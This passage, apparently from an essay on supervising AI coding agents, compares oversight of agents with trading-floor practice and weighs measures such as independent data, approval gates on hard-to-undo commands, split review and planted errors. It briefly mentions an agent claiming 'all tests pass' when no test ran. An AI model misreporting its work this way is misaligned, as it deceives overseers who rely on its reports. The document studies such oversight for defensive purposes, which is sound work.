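An overseer needs some information that the agent didn't write, just as a dealer needs a price from a different source than the one the quoting program uses. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that a dashboard could flag a claim such as "all tests pass" when the log contains no test run. Their examples show that such a flag would sometimes be justified, but they didn't test whether people would act on it.

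The Citigroup case suggests setting a firm limit on the few most dangerous actions instead of showing a long list of warnings that people can dismiss. This looks practical for coding agents. Of the 355,942 actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, only 1,148 matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a whole folder. That is about one for every five sessions, so requiring a person to approve each one first would rarely interrupt anyone. This rule would miss harmful actions that don't fit the pattern, and people might still approve requests without reading them.

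An organisation with many agents could also copy the varied screens at International Securities by having one person read the logs while another looks only at the results, and seating them close enough to talk. This might have helped with the aquarium prices, if one of them had checked the aquarium's website before seeing the agent's assumptions. It would also take more staff time than having one person skim a summary, and the traders still suffered the Honeywell loss despite their different screens.

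Overseers could also keep doing some of the work themselves, as dealers do. The link between programming skill and catching errors gives this idea some support. A firm could plant occasional errors to keep overseers alert, but this is more doubtful. If one visible failure makes people careful for only a single task, the firm would have to plant so many errors that overseers would spend much of their time looking for them.
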